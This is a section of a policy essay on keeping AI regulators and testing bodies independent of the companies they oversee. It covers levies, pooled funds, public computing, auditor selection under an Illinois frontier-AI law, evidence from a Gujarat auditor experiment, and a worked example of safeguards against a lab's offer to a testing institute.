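### Paying for oversight without gifts

The other way to protect a regulator is to fund it well enough that it can afford to refuse gifts. Illinois does this with a levy on large developers of frontier models. The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, known as SB 315 before Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July 2026, requires each developer to pay its share of the cost of administering the law and, from 2027, to file an annual statement with the state's emergency management agency.

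Suppose the law costs $4 million a year to run and eight developers pay equal shares of $500,000. If the agency is strict and one developer leaves the state, the other seven pay about $571,000 each and the agency loses nothing, whereas a donor can withdraw its money. The tobacco guidelines also allow levies like this one, since the law requires them. Unlike the FDA's fees, the Illinois levy doesn't come with performance goals negotiated with the industry.

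Companies can also give to a common fund that none of them controls. The Health Effects Institute, an American research body founded in 1980, gets about half of its core budget from the Environmental Protection Agency and half from vehicle manufacturers. In 2000 it published a reanalysis of two studies that had linked fine-particle pollution to early deaths, and largely confirmed their findings. Industry had attacked the studies because the agency used them to justify stricter limits on pollution. The case shows that industry funding doesn't have to produce the answer industry wants, though one case doesn't prove that pooling works, and the government's half of the money surely helped. An AI tester could draw credits from a similar pool without being indebted to a particular company.

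Publicly owned computers are a third source of support. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3312* (2026), a bill introduced in February, proposed a public computing cloud called ILCompute, but the law that passed in July leaves it out. With public computers, university researchers would not have to rely on donated cloud credits, and testers could run models that anyone can download. The computers would be much less useful for testing Claude or ChatGPT, because testers would still need the developer's permission or a legal right to examine those systems.

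### Who picks the auditor

A company's main leverage over a tester is its ability to withhold access, which a legal right of access removes. The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission such a right, and Illinois gives one to private auditors. Illinois is the only state to require outside audits of large frontier developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). From 2028, companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train the largest models must have an audit every year. The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law, including whether it has followed its own published safety framework, but doesn't decide whether a model is safe.

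The company chooses the auditor and pays it. The law contains several protections against the obvious problem:

- Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result.
- The auditor must see everything it reasonably needs, including unredacted documents, although the company can forbid it to take notes or copies.
- Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state.
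- A company that skips the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million, or $3 million for a later violation.

The law forbids a company to cut its auditor's fee this year because of a bad report, but the company can still hire a different auditor next year. An auditor that charges $1 million a year and hopes to keep the client for five more years could therefore lose $5 million in fees by being too strict.

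The best evidence on this problem comes from an experiment with 473 polluting plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). The plants normally chose and paid their own environmental auditors. For about half of them, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people recheck some of their readings. In the second year, they also paid auditors for accuracy. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution standard, and the plants then polluted less. Because the researchers changed several things at once, it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from taking the choice of auditor away from the plants.

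Illinois could do something similar by choosing the auditors itself and billing the developers, as it already does for its other costs, but it would need enough auditors to choose from. Malackowski and Malackowski (2026) argue in a newspaper column, *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, that the law describes a profession that doesn't exist yet. The few people who can audit a frontier model have often worked for a developer or hope to. One expert told Wei and colleagues that auditors and AI companies also attend the same events, which can give them a shared outlook even without any payment.

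Licensing auditors would be a compromise. A draft federal bill, the "Great American AI Act", would have the government license and oversee the auditors that developers hire, according to DLA Piper (2026). Virginia has ordered its officials to study a similar system. An auditor that approved everything could lose its licence, which would balance the risk of losing a client for being strict. Developers could still look for the most lenient licensed auditor.

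The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump in September 2026, is weaker than the Illinois law. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. These commitments are voluntary, and minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. However, the auditors should be in place a year before Illinois requires any, which could help create a profession of AI auditors.

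Illinois also sought to prevent a voluntary federal scheme from simply replacing its law. A developer may follow federal standards instead, but only if they require equivalent audits and incident reports. A developer that chooses this option violates Illinois law if it breaks those standards, even if the federal government treats them as guidance. Anthropic and OpenAI backed the Act.

### What strict rules cost

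The tobacco guidelines assume an "irreconcilable conflict" between the industry and public health, and tell governments to deal with tobacco companies only when strictly necessary. A health ministry loses little by following that advice because it does not need the industry's products, but an AI regulator that did the same would become less competent, and the rest of government would lose a useful product.

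Some evidence from medicine supports this worry. A systematic review, *Barriers and facilitators to the uptake of new medicines into clinical practice*, found that doctors adopted new medicines more slowly in places that restricted sales visits or gifts. One of the stronger studies it reviewed suggested that limits on gifts slowed adoption more than disclosure did. A rule that does more to reduce a company's influence may therefore also delay a useful product for longer. Whether the delay harms patients depends on whether the new drug is better than the old one or only more expensive.

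How much a ban on gifts would harm a regulator depends on what it could buy instead. ChatGPT cost $191 per user per year before the one-dollar deal, so a regulator with 500 staff could buy it for everyone for $95,500 a year. Losing a free chatbot therefore wouldn't threaten the regulator's competence. But a regulator can't buy access to an unreleased model if the developer doesn't want to sell it. A rule that treats both gifts the same way will be either too weak for the chatbot or too strict for the unreleased model.

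The recipient's role also matters. If a parks service has to refuse a free tool, visitors may get slower answers to their letters, with almost no benefit to AI regulation. A general ban would be hardest on poor countries, which have the least money to replace the tools they refuse.

Rules about people have similar drawbacks. Wei and colleagues warn that limits on moves between industry and government must leave room for officials with technical skill. Paying regulators better could ease the problem by letting agencies hire experts instead of borrowing them.

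### One offer to a testing body

Suppose an AI lab offers the public institute that tests its models $1.5 million a year in free model use, two engineers on loan and three weeks' access to each new model before release. The institute has a budget of $10 million. It has found a flaw in the lab's latest model, and publishing the flaw would add a 20% risk of losing access to the next ten models, an expected loss of two tests. The table shows what each safeguard would change.

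| Safeguard | Effect on the offer | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Gift ban covering credits and staff | The institute pays for its own model use | The lab can still withdraw early access |
| Disclosure | The public knows the terms, so withdrawing access would embarrass the lab | Staff still want to keep the lab happy |
| Screening | An outside panel rejects the engineers, who would be assessing their employer | The panel can't replace their knowledge |
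| Firewall | Another office manages the credits | The testers know who supplies the model |
| Recusal | The engineers work only on other companies' models | They would see rivals' secrets |
| Levy | All large developers pay for testing by law | Access is still voluntary |
| Legal right of access | Publishing no longer puts future tests at risk | The lab can still be slow and unhelpful |
| Outside audit | A second team may find the flaw and report it | The lab chooses the team |

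A gift ban on its own could leave the institute worse off. $1.5 million a year pays for seven large sets of tests at $200,000 each. The institute would lose those tests and still risk losing its access whenever it published something the lab disliked. With a levy, it could refuse the credits and still run the same tests. Disclosure costs little and might help more than its record in medicine suggests. If fear of embarrassment halved the risk of losing access, from 20% to 10%, the expected loss from publishing would fall from two future tests to one.

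Only the legal right of access removes that drawback completely, but legislation can take years. Until then, the institute could decline the engineers and the credits, and accept early access under a published three-year agreement. The agreement should let the institute publish its findings after giving the lab a short time to fix dangerous flaws, and bar the lab from ending access over those findings. The lab could still break the agreement, but it would have to do so publicly.
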